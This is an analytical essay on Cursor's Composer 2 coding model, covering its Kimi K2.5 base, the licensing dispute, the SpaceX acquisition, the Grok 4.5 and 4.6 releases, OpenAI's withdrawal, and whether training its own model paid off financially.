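With Composer 2, Cursor no longer had to pay a rival every time a customer used an agent. But it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it relied on other companies' servers, and it had far fewer chips than the labs it was competing with. Many of its customers also still wanted Claude or GPT.

### How the base model became known

Cursor's launch post of 19 March 2026 presented Composer 2 as a new model from Cursor and did not name a base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) pointed out. The post credited the improvement to Cursor's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining means further training of an existing model, so specialists could tell that Cursor had started from one, but not which one.

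Within hours, a developer found an identifier in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, according to Tunguz. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. He concluded that Cursor had almost certainly made Composer 2 by training Kimi further, and publicly asked Truell why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees. Du later deleted his post, and a second Moonshot employee deleted a similar one.

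On 20 March, Moonshot's Kimi account took a very different tone, congratulating Cursor and saying it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. In the statement, which Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Moonshot said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorised commercial partnership. Du had apparently not known about this, which would be understandable if Moonshot's contract was with Fireworks and not with Cursor.

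Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the technical report it published later that month.

The Decoder suspected that Cursor hadn't named Kimi because doing so would have meant admitting that it couldn't build a leading model by itself. This is a guess, and Cursor's managers may have thought the base model mattered less than their own training. The Decoder also argued that Cursor had missed a chance to tell a good story about a small team coming close to Anthropic's results by improving a free model.

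### What the Kimi licence requires

Moonshot distributes Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use and change software for almost any purpose. Moonshot's one added condition is that a company must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in a product's user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. The condition also covers works derived from the model, so a company can't avoid it by training the model further.

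Cursor had far fewer than 100 million users, but its annualized revenue of $2 billion in early March works out to about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. The public licence would therefore have required Cursor to show Kimi's name to everyone who used Composer 2.

The added condition requires credit, not payment, so Du's question about fees went beyond it. A company that owns a model can give a partner different terms from the public ones, so Moonshot's statement that it had authorised the partnership settled the complaint, at least between the companies. The partnership's terms are not public, so outsiders don't know whether Moonshot receives part of what Cursor pays Fireworks, or what it agreed about displaying the name.

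### How much of Composer 2 was Cursor's work

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, responded to the disclosure by saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's own training, eWeek reported. The Decoder reported the same statement as a quarter of the *pretraining*. That is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that Cursor's continued pretraining took three times as much computing as all of Moonshot's pretraining.

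eWeek's version fits better with what Cassano said, which was that Cursor's continued pretraining was almost on the scale of an original run. If Moonshot used one unit of computing, Cursor used about three, and continued pretraining took at most about one of those. The other two units, half of the total, would have gone mostly to reinforcement learning. This is a rough calculation, since Robinson gave a round number and Cassano may not have been comparing the run with Kimi's.

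Each company's share of the computing also doesn't measure how much it contributed to the result. In Cursor's continued pretraining, each doubling of training brought roughly the same improvement. If that pattern held from the start, going from Moonshot's one unit of computing to the total of four would add two doublings' worth of improvement. Moonshot's unit includes all the earlier doublings, which turned an untrained model into one that could write code. In Cursor's own tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 59% as high as Composer 2 on CursorBench and 88% as high on SWE-bench Multilingual before Cursor trained it.

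Cursor can fairly call Composer 2 its own model in a commercial sense. It controls the trained parameters, sets the price and decides when to change the model, and Moonshot can't raise the price per token. But Composer 2 isn't Cursor's own in the way that Claude is Anthropic's, because Moonshot chose the design and size, and Cursor needed someone else to release a better open-weight model if it wanted a better starting point. Two months later, Composer 2.5 still started from Kimi K2.5.

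### Concerns about a Chinese base model

eWeek noted that the missing name can matter to teams that check where a supplier's model comes from and which companies helped make it. Some businesses have rules about Chinese technology, and they can't apply those rules to a model whose origin they don't know.

Composer ran on servers in the United States and Europe, and a copy of a model can run there without contacting the company that made the original. Using Composer 2 therefore sent nothing to Moonshot, which answers the most obvious worry, that private code might end up in China. Using Moonshot's own paid service would have sent data to the company.

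The original training may also have left the model with habits nobody has noticed, such as writing insecure code in certain situations, and the location of the servers does not change that risk. Cursor's further training changed the model a great deal, but it rewarded success at coding tasks and did not test for hidden behaviour. Any base model from another company, including an American one, carries the same risk, although a customer may trust some companies more than others.

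Cursor also had few alternatives. The three base models it tested, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, were all Chinese. Tunguz calculated that the leading American open models were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for Chinese ones. Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old. Because models were improving so quickly, a company that insisted on an American base would have started its training well behind.

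### Fireworks AI and the servers

Moonshot described Fireworks' platform in a statement as being for both reinforcement learning and running models. Fireworks ran Composer during the practice sessions, and a second supplier, Together AI, provided Blackwell chips for the live service.

Relying on a hosting company is much less risky than relying on Anthropic. Cursor could move Composer to another host if Fireworks raised its prices, but it could not take Claude elsewhere if Anthropic did the same. Fifteen companies were already selling the unmodified Kimi K2.5. These hosts also don't have popular coding tools of their own.

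According to The Decoder, Cursor's commercial licence for Kimi ran through Fireworks, so leaving Fireworks might have meant making a new agreement with Moonshot. Without one, Cursor could still have used the public licence, which required it to show the name "Kimi K2.5" on the screen. That would have been embarrassing in March, but no great threat to the business once everyone knew Cursor was using Kimi.

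### Chips and the SpaceX partnership

Chips were harder to get. According to Cassano, Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs when the largest laboratories had millions. In April 2026, Cursor formed a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, along with its Grok models and data centres. Quartz (2026) reported that the partnership would combine Cursor's product and reach among software engineers with Colossus, a supercomputer that SpaceX rates as equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Truell said he looked forward to scaling up Composer.

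*SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX would either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work. This was unusual because a company that needs chips normally pays the company that owns them. The $10 billion was about three times what investors had put into Cursor since its founding.

Tunguz (2026) explained the deal by what each side lacked. In late 2025, xAI's models processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. By April 2026, that had fallen by 90%, to 0.6 trillion. Millions of developers used Cursor, but it depended on rivals for its models. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, so xAI's overall decline may have been smaller, but SpaceX clearly had more computing capacity than customers of its own models needed.

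Through the partnership, SpaceX reportedly gave Cursor access to tens of thousands of GPUs for Composer 2.5, which came out in May. Cursor announced that month that it was also training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing. The new model would need no base model, so Cursor would no longer depend on open-weight releases from Moonshot or anyone else.

Truell gave more details on 16 June at Compile, Cursor's first large conference. He said the new model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and that its pretraining had used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (机器之心, 2026). That makes it about 1.5 times the size of Kimi K2.5.

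Truell also said that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Some people questioned how he could know. If he was right, Composer 2 was more than half as large as Opus 4.6, and its smaller size explains less of the tenfold price gap than Cassano suggested. But running costs depend mainly on active parameters, and Truell was comparing total parameters.

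### The purchase

SpaceX announced the final agreement on the same day as the conference. It paid entirely in shares and based the number on its average share price over the seven trading days before completion, according to Dina (2026) in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. The companies completed the deal on 14 August, and Anysphere became a SpaceX subsidiary.

SpaceX's accounts show a purchase price of $42.5 billion for Cursor, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future work, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. The awards, which pay employees to stay, make up more than a third of the $65.9 billion total. That total is slightly more than the headline price of $60 billion, perhaps because SpaceX's share price had moved or because some of the awards were new.

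Cursor wrote in its notice about the completed sale that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs and could offer more capable models at lower cost. It is less certain how much of that fleet Cursor's team can use. Deutscher pointed out that SpaceX had recently made data centre deals with Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity it was leasing to those rivals, and that it might eventually have to choose between the two uses.

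Whenever SpaceX, Cursor's parent company, keeps chips for its own models, it gives up some income from customers like Anthropic, whose payments to SpaceX can reach $3.1 billion a month. Cursor therefore competes for space in SpaceX's data centres with Anthropic, the company it used to depend on for models.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceX's AI division and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It was probably the large model that Truell described in June. *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5* (Bao) cites a report by The Information that the two companies trained their joint model from scratch at the Colossus data centre and delayed it to make it more efficient to run. Quartz (2026) reported that they used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. This is fewer than the 100,000 GPUs that Truell mentioned, but the GB300 is a newer and faster chip, and the two figures may describe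 different stages of training.

Cursor provided data and training expertise, and SpaceX provided most of the computing. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the companies used a broader mix of training data than for Composer 2.5, including research papers and problems from science and mathematics. They also had large groups of agents build practice environments for reinforcement learning. An engineer specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and the agents built and tested the rest. Cursor estimated that some of them would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

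Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase. According to xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the model had a longer run of supplementary training than Grok 4.5. SpaceX's AI division then used Grok 4.5 to write new worked examples for the supervised stage and removed the faulty ones. Cursor described Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

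| Model | Release in 2026 | Starting point | Input / output | Fast input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | March | Kimi K2.5 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $1.50 / $7.50 |
| Composer 2.5 | May | Kimi K2.5 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $3 / $15 |
| Grok 4.5 | July | trained from scratch | $2 / $6 | $4 / $18 |
| Grok 4.6 | August | Grok 4.5 | $2 / $6 | $4 / $12 |

Grok 4.5 cost four times as much as standard Composer 2.5 for input and 2.4 times as much for output. Cached tokens cost $0.50 per million, according to Handy AI. With Cursor's usual mix of tokens, Grok 4.5 averaged $0.68 per million, which was 2.8 times the price of standard Composer 2.5 but less than the $0.83 average for Composer 2.5 Fast, the default version. A customer using the default could therefore switch to standard Grok 4.5, a larger model, and pay less per token.

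Grok 4.6 came closer to the top score on Cursor's own coding test, CursorBench 3.2, than on DeepSWE or a new version of Terminal-Bench. It scored 69.9% on CursorBench, compared with 70.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 Max and 56.1% for Composer 2.5. On DeepSWE, it scored 65.9%, compared with 70% for Fable 5 Max and 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol Max. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 26%, while Fable 5 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol Max both scored over 34%.

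Part of this pattern may come from a mistake in Grok 4.5's training data, which included an earlier copy of Cursor's own code. Cursor disclosed that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, but could not tell how large the advantage was. Cursor said it had removed the copy for future models, but if Grok 4.6 continued from Grok 4.5's parameters, the new model may have kept some of what Grok 4.5 had learned from the code.

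### Whether Composer is still in development

Cursor removed Composer 2's page from its documentation on 8 July, the day it released Grok 4.5, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. Composer 2 had launched less than four months earlier.

Handy AI concluded that the Composer line appeared to be dead, "at least for now". Cursor denied this. In its Grok 4.5 announcement, it said that Composer 2.5 would remain available and that it would release new models of the same size. In August, Cursor repeated on a help page that it was not withdrawing Composer. It recommended Grok 4.6 for long or difficult jobs and Composer for everyday coding where speed and cost matter most. According to xAI, SpaceX's AI division also added Composer 2.5 to its own coding tool, Grok Build, which was then a separate product.

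Composer 2.5 was still on sale in late 2026, and The X Subscription covers it. But by early December, more than six months after Composer 2.5's release, no successor had appeared. Cursor had never before gone four months without releasing a new Composer. Over the same period, it worked with SpaceX on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Cursor may still keep its promise of new models in Composer's size, and they might carry the Grok name, since SpaceX has already replaced the name Cursor. But most of the visible training effort since July has gone into Grok.

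Cursor has good reason to keep a small model, because its router needs something cheap for simple requests and a large allowance costs less to provide when the model is cheap to run. A future small Grok could serve just as well. If it did, the Composer name would disappear, but Cursor's strategy would stay the same.

### OpenAI withdraws its models

The sale to SpaceX gave Cursor chips but put its access to other companies' models at risk. On 28 August, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the last day, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said that, because of its past experience with Musk's companies, it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

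The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, according to the technology site tbreak. OpenAI could not have used that clause while Cursor was independent. Truell replied that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's earliest users and had trusted its platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reported that OpenAI also withheld its next model, Astra.

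OpenAI may be sincere about its stated reason, but it also had a commercial one. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. It also noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. They would then be OpenAI's direct customers and have less reason to stay with Cursor.

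Losing access to OpenAI's models probably did Cursor little immediate damage. Beam AI's *OpenAI Cut Off Cursor's Model Access* (2026) reports that only 5% of Cursor's traffic used them. That figure comes from a software vendor's blog, so it may be unreliable, but it is consistent with Vantage's August figures, in which four Claude models accounted for almost 83% of businesses' spending on AI models.

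OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access but gave no new date, AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported. When SpaceX renamed the product at the end of November, it added models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers to its terminal tool, but none from OpenAI. Truell, by then a senior vice president at SpaceX's AI division, said the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice, according to Ehsan.

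Truell can keep that promise only with the suppliers' help. Losing 5% of traffic is an inconvenience that Composer and Grok can largely make up for. Losing Claude would be far worse because so many business customers use it. Anthropic now has the same reason as OpenAI to see Cursor as part of a rival.

### What SpaceX paid for

The purchase may mean that an independent toolmaker could not afford to build leading models. Truell seems to have thought something similar, since he told the June conference that scale was the only lasting advantage left in AI. Cursor also began training from scratch only after it gained access to SpaceX's computers.

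But a single training run was probably within Cursor's means. SemiAnalysis put the cost of a B200 chip at $1.95 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 chips would cost about $140 million a month, or $420 million for three months. Newer chips in one large, closely connected cluster would cost more, and experiments, staff and failed attempts would add to the total. Even so, Cursor had raised over $3 billion from investors and was discussing a new round at a valuation above $50 billion when SpaceX made its offer.

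Cursor could not have kept pace after that. Anthropic's highest monthly payment to SpaceX for computers is about 22 times that $140 million, and roughly equal to everything Cursor had ever raised. Each new generation of models would have needed a larger training run, while Cursor was making almost no gross profit. The purchase is better evidence that Cursor could not afford years of competition at this level than that it could not afford to start.

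Composer is another possible explanation for why Cursor was worth $60 billion. The timing gives this some support, because SpaceX made its offer about a month after Composer 2 came out. Composer showed that Cursor's researchers could turn an open-weight model into one that came close to Opus 4.6, and it probably helped bring Cursor's gross margin above zero.

Cursor's customers explain more of the price. Investors were already discussing a valuation of more than $50 billion, so SpaceX offered at most a fifth more. Deutscher attributed the price to the platform's popularity. Sacra described the purchase as a way to combine a very fast-growing software company with xAI's more than 700,000 GPUs. Ehsan reported that Cursor brought in $608 million between the deal's completion and the end of September. At that rate, Cursor would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, slightly more than Sacra's earlier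 estimate, and the price would be 13 times annual revenue.

Nobody can separate Composer's share exactly, because it helped produce some of that revenue and lowered the cost of earning it. But SpaceX did not need to spend $60 billion to get a model like Composer 2, since anyone could download the base model. That download did not include Cursor's customers, the records of how they work, or the people who had learned to train models on those records. SpaceX has used all of these for Grok, while Composer has not advanced since May.

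## Whether Cursor could have managed without its own model

Composer 2 was cheap to run, but Cursor first had to pay to train it. Cursor had other ways to stop losing money on its subscribers, such as charging them more, buying cheaper models or waiting for prices to fall. Competitors tried several of these.

### When training a model pays

Training a model saves money if

tokens moved to the model × (supplier's price − own running cost) > cost of training and staff

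Cursor has not published what Composer 2 cost to train, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose Cursor used 15,000 chips for three months. At $1.95 per chip per hour, they would cost $64 million. A team of 100 people, at $1 million a year each, would add $25 million over the same three months. Data and failed experiments might bring the total to $100 million. Suppose also that Composer costs $0.10 per million tokens to run, slightly more than the earlier estimate.

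The table shows how many tokens Cursor would have to move to recover the $100 million. The supplier prices are averages for Cursor's mix of tokens.

| Model that Composer replaces | Supplier's price per million | Saving per million | Tokens needed | Per month, if Composer lasts a year | Per month, if it lasts two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.11 | $1.01 | 99 trillion | 8 trillion | 50 trillion |
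| Claude Opus 5.5 (late 2026) | $0.71 | $0.61 | 164 trillion | 14 trillion | 82 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.55 | $0.45 | 222 trillion | 19 trillion | 111 trillion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (late 2026) | $0.35 | $0.25 | 400 trillion | 33 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 from a hosting company | $0.17 | $0.07 | 1,429 trillion | 119 trillion | 714 trillion |

In early March 2026, Cursor was bringing in about $167 million a month and spending roughly as much to serve its customers. That would buy 150 trillion tokens at the average Opus price, or 300 trillion at GPT-5.4's.

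Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2. To pay for itself in those two months, Composer 2 had to handle 50 trillion tokens a month that would otherwise have gone to Opus, between a sixth and a third of all use on Cursor. That seems achievable, since Composer 1.5 was already the second most popular model there. But if training cost $300 million, Composer 2 would have needed about 150 trillion tokens a month, possibly all the tokens Cursor's customers used.

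Expecting Composer 2 to earn back its cost in two months is a harsh test, because Cursor could reuse the base model, the training system and many of the practice tasks for Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5 has also been on sale for more than six months, so it has had longer to earn back its own cost.

Falling supplier prices make it harder for Cursor to justify building its own model. To recover the same $100 million, a model that replaces GPT-6.2 Sol has to handle four times as many tokens as one that replaces Opus 4.6. The real effect is somewhat smaller because the better chips and software that let suppliers cut prices also reduce Cursor's cost of running its own model.

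If Cursor's customers had been happy with unmodified Kimi K2.5, training would have made little financial sense. Cursor could save only 7 cents per million tokens by running a model itself instead of paying a hosting company. The larger saving depended on making Kimi good enough to replace Opus.

The table also applies only to usage covered by a subscription. When customers paid for extra tokens at the supplier's price, their payments covered the supplier's bill, so moving them to Composer didn't save Cursor $1.01. Cursor gained only about $0.14 per million tokens, the difference between Composer 2's average price of $0.24 and its running cost.

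Cursor's size also affected whether training its own model made financial sense. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools*, an April 2026 comparison of toolmakers, cites an estimate by the analyst firm Foundamental that Cursor paid Anthropic about $650 million a year when its annualized revenue was roughly $500 million. Moving half of its Anthropic usage to Composer would have saved about $300 million a year, enough to train three models at $100 million each but not to train one every two months.

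According to the same comparison, a company with its own chips can serve extra tokens for almost nothing. This is true only while some of the chips would otherwise sit idle, because once they are all busy, serving more tokens requires more chips.

### Charging customers the full price

Cursor could have made customers pay the supplier's price for everything they used. GitHub did this with its coding tool Copilot in June 2026. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* explains that each plan now includes credits equal to its price, from which GitHub deducts the cost of tokens at each model's list price. Copilot Pro costs $10 a month, which covers about 11 of the twenty-call jobs described earlier at the average price for Opus 4.6 in Cursor's mix.

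GitHub gave the same reason Cursor had given in 2025. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and GitHub had absorbed much of the extra cost of longer sessions.

Under these terms, GitHub can't lose money on heavy users, but as with Cursor's 2025 terms, it makes no gross profit on them unless it gets a discount on the models.

Cursor's main weakness was that individual programmers could leave for the flat-price plans that Anthropic and OpenAI sold. Large customers could instead switch to open-source harnesses. Constantin reported that some companies were replacing both Cursor and Claude Code with them, which cut their bills by as much as 97%. Few companies are likely to save that much, but a toolmaker that charges full price for someone else's model needs a harness that customers can't easily replace.

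### Discounts and cheaper third-party models

The next table starts from Cursor's gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and shows how other changes might have affected it. It assumes that all of Cursor's direct costs were payments for models at Opus prices, so it overstates every improvement a little.

| Change | Direct cost per $100 of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
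| None | $123 | −23% |
| 15% discount from suppliers | $105 | −5% |
| Routing that saves 20% | $98 | +2% |
| Routing that saves 30% | $86 | +14% |
| 15% discount and routing that saves 30% | $73 | +27% |
| A third of the work moved to Composer | $86 | +14% |

A discount from Anthropic would have been the easiest change for customers, because they wouldn't have noticed it. But the 10% to 15% that Anthropic used to give businesses wouldn't have been enough for Cursor to break even, and Cursor may already have been getting a larger discount. To reach the 70% margin of an ordinary software company, it would have needed a 76% discount. Anthropic had little reason to offer that to a company whose customers it wanted for Claude Code.

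Routing, which sends easy requests to cheap models, looks much more promising. Gergely found that a top model can cost 10 to 20 times as much as an average one. He quotes Matan Grinberg, co-founder of the coding-agent company Factory, who guessed that open models were good enough for about 60% of coding work, measured by spending. If a model at a tenth of the price did that 60%, the total bill would fall by 54%.

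Companies advertise smaller savings. Factory claims its router saves 20% to 25%, and a competitor, Not Diamond, claims about 30%. One reason is that switching models mid-conversation loses the cached input. A router also has to guess how hard a request is before any model has tried it. Grinberg sells a router, so his 60% may also be optimistic.

Cursor reported that three large customers that tried its router in July 2026 saved 30% to 50% compared with sending every request to Opus 4.8. The router could use Cursor's own models, including Composer for everyday requests, which weakens the evidence these savings provide that Cursor could have managed without its own model.

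Even at the lower figures, routing could have brought Cursor's gross margin to slightly above zero, roughly where it was by April 2026. But the winter figure probably already included some of that saving, because Auto had been choosing models for customers since 2025 and the first Composer had been out for three months.

Gross margin makes having its own model look more profitable for Cursor than it is, because companies usually exclude training costs from it. At a revenue of $167 million a month, moving a third of the work to Composer would save Cursor about $62 million a month. Training a new $100 million model every two months would take $50 million of that. Developing a router also costs money, but far less.

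### Using an open model without further training

Cursor could have offered Kimi K2.5 without training it further. That would have avoided the cost of training and given Cursor a cheap model as soon as Moonshot released it. But the unmodified model was weaker, scoring 31.9% on CursorBench 3.1, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2.

Open models soon caught up on score, but not on cost. The table gives results from Cursor's July 2026 leaderboard.

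| Model | Score | Cost per task | Steps | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 Max | 54.6% | $3.11 | 83 | 51,312 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 | 70 | 32,902 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 40 | 14,163 |
| GLM 5.2 High | 50.7% | $2.46 | 76 | 30,621 |

Less than four months after Composer 2's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code matched its score at 3.4 times the cost per task. Most of the extra cost probably came from Kimi taking more steps. If both models start with a 20,000-token prompt and the conversation grows by 2,100 tokens a step, a 70-step task uses 2.7 times as much input as a 40-step task.

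Cursor could have run Kimi K2.7 Code itself and avoided paying a hosting company's profit margin, but the model would still have taken 70 steps. Training in the harness, with a penalty for wasted effort, seems to have saved money that cheaper hosting could not have saved. However, Cursor got these results on its own test, and Kimi might need fewer steps in a harness that suits it better.

At list prices, GPT-5.5 was a cheaper outside model of that quality than Kimi K2.7 Code. Its estimated cost at Composer 2's score, given earlier, was about $1.53 a task, a fifth less than Kimi's $1.92.

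### Waiting for prices to fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Their paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

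The decline is fastest, at 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a score, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

If costs fell 13-fold a year, GPT-5.5's $1.53 would drop to Composer 2's 56 cents in just under five months, or in less than three at the faster early rate. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not coding, so this estimate could easily have been wrong for Cursor. But it fits what happened with Composer 2.5, whose score OpenAI matched at about the same cost roughly four months after its release.

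Composer therefore gave Cursor a cost advantage of only a few months. But Cursor was losing about $70 million a quarter over the winter, so waiting five more months at that rate would have cost nearly $120 million, about as much as the assumed training bill. The loss would probably have been larger, because Cursor's revenue was growing so fast. Cursor had the cash to cover it, but would have ended up with no model of its own and no experience of training one.

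Lower prices for last year's quality also help only if customers will accept that quality. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold. A customer who always picks the best model will therefore see prices go up.

Usage can also grow faster than prices fall. According to *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools*, Cursor's agent usage grew 15-fold in a year. Even if the price per token had fallen to a tenth, the total bill would have risen by half.

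Many buyers seem to insist on the newest models, judging by how much Vantage found businesses still spent on Claude in August 2026. But they probably accept models only as good as last year's for routine work, though not for hard problems.

Composer was also cheaper than the leading models but not better, so if customers had accepted only the best model, training Composer would have helped Cursor no more than waiting.

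### What other toolmakers did

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, followed a path very similar to Cursor's. Its own models began at Windsurf, which Cognition now owns. Cognition's *SWE-1* (2025) announced a model that was about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet at using tools and cheaper to serve. Windsurf's paying customers could use it free for a promotional period, and everyone got unlimited use of a smaller version. The announcement came ten months before Composer 2 and followed the same reasoning, that a company can be more generous with a model it doesn't have to buy.

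*The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* describes Cognition's models as trained from scratch, but Sacra's more recent profile says that Cognition trains open models further, as Cursor does. The price tracker CloudPrice lists Cognition's SWE-1.6 at $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, the same prices as Composer 2.

Cognition still buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its desktop product also lets customers connect outside agents such as Codex, which Cognition doesn't pay to run.

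Cognition (2026) announced in December that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, with annualized revenue above $1.4 billion. It had made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient, although it did not separate the effect of its models from that of its harness. Its gross margin is not public. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* described Cognition as growing quickly and spending heavily, so having its own models had not made it profitable overall.

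Microsoft charged Copilot customers by the token, but it also trained its own coding models. It released the first, MAI-Code-1-Flash, in June 2026 and included it in every Copilot plan. Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) reports that the model has only 5 billion parameters but beat Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on all four coding benchmarks in Microsoft's tests. A month later, Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to cut costs (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*).

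In November, GitHub (2026) added two more models to Copilot, MAI Code 2 for complex work and MAI Code 2 Flash for routine changes. *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) described this as a bet that most software teams need affordable models more than the best one for every job. Microsoft can easily afford Claude and GPT, so its decision suggests that supplier prices were high enough to make training worthwhile for any very large toolmaker, even one that wasn't short of money.

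Augment Code, which had raised $252 million, tried training its own models and gave up. Its chief executive reasoned that new general models overtake specialised ones every few months. Augment relied instead on finding the right parts of a customer's code to show the model, and later offered a router called Prism. In April 2026 its annualized revenue was about $20 million.

*The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* concludes from such cases that independent toolmakers almost have to train their own models to survive at scale, because none that relied only on outside models had passed $100 million in revenue. But Cursor's annualized revenue reached $500 million in June 2025, four months before the first Composer, when its agents ran on other companies' models and its own models only completed code. Cursor trained a model for its agents after it had grown, partly because the savings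 were by then large enough to cover the cost. Likewise, Augment's small revenue may be a reason it stopped training models, at least as much as a result of stopping.

### Reasons other than margin

Speed alone didn't require further training. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* puts Composer at about 200 tokens a second, compared with roughly 70 for Claude, but Nebius sold unmodified Kimi K2.5 at about 390. Training instead helped by reducing the number of steps a task needed.

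A model suited to its product was much harder for Cursor to get elsewhere, because it couldn't train Claude or GPT to write short summaries, use Cursor's search tool well or stop when an easy task was finished.

Having its own model probably also gave Cursor more bargaining power with suppliers, because it could credibly threaten to switch. Unmodified Kimi K2.5 would have been a weak alternative in March 2026, because it scored far below Opus 4.6 on CursorBench. Composer 2 was a much stronger one, scoring slightly above Opus. Buying from several suppliers also provides some of this bargaining power. There is no public evidence that Cursor got a lower price from any supplier because of Composer.

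Investors cared about Composer as well. In April 2026, Cursor was reportedly raising at least $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* noted that the most closely studied detail was Cursor's positive margin on business customers, which it credited mainly to Composer. Higher prices or better routing could have produced a similar margin, but higher prices might have slowed the growth that investors were paying for.

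Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, two months before the end of a quarter in which it lost 23 cents on every dollar of revenue. That is hard to reconcile with Bao's claim that Cursor had repeatedly struggled to raise money while its margin was negative. Investors were evidently willing to fund the losses for a while. Composer gave them a reason to expect the losses to end, but a company growing as quickly as Cursor could probably have raised more money without it.
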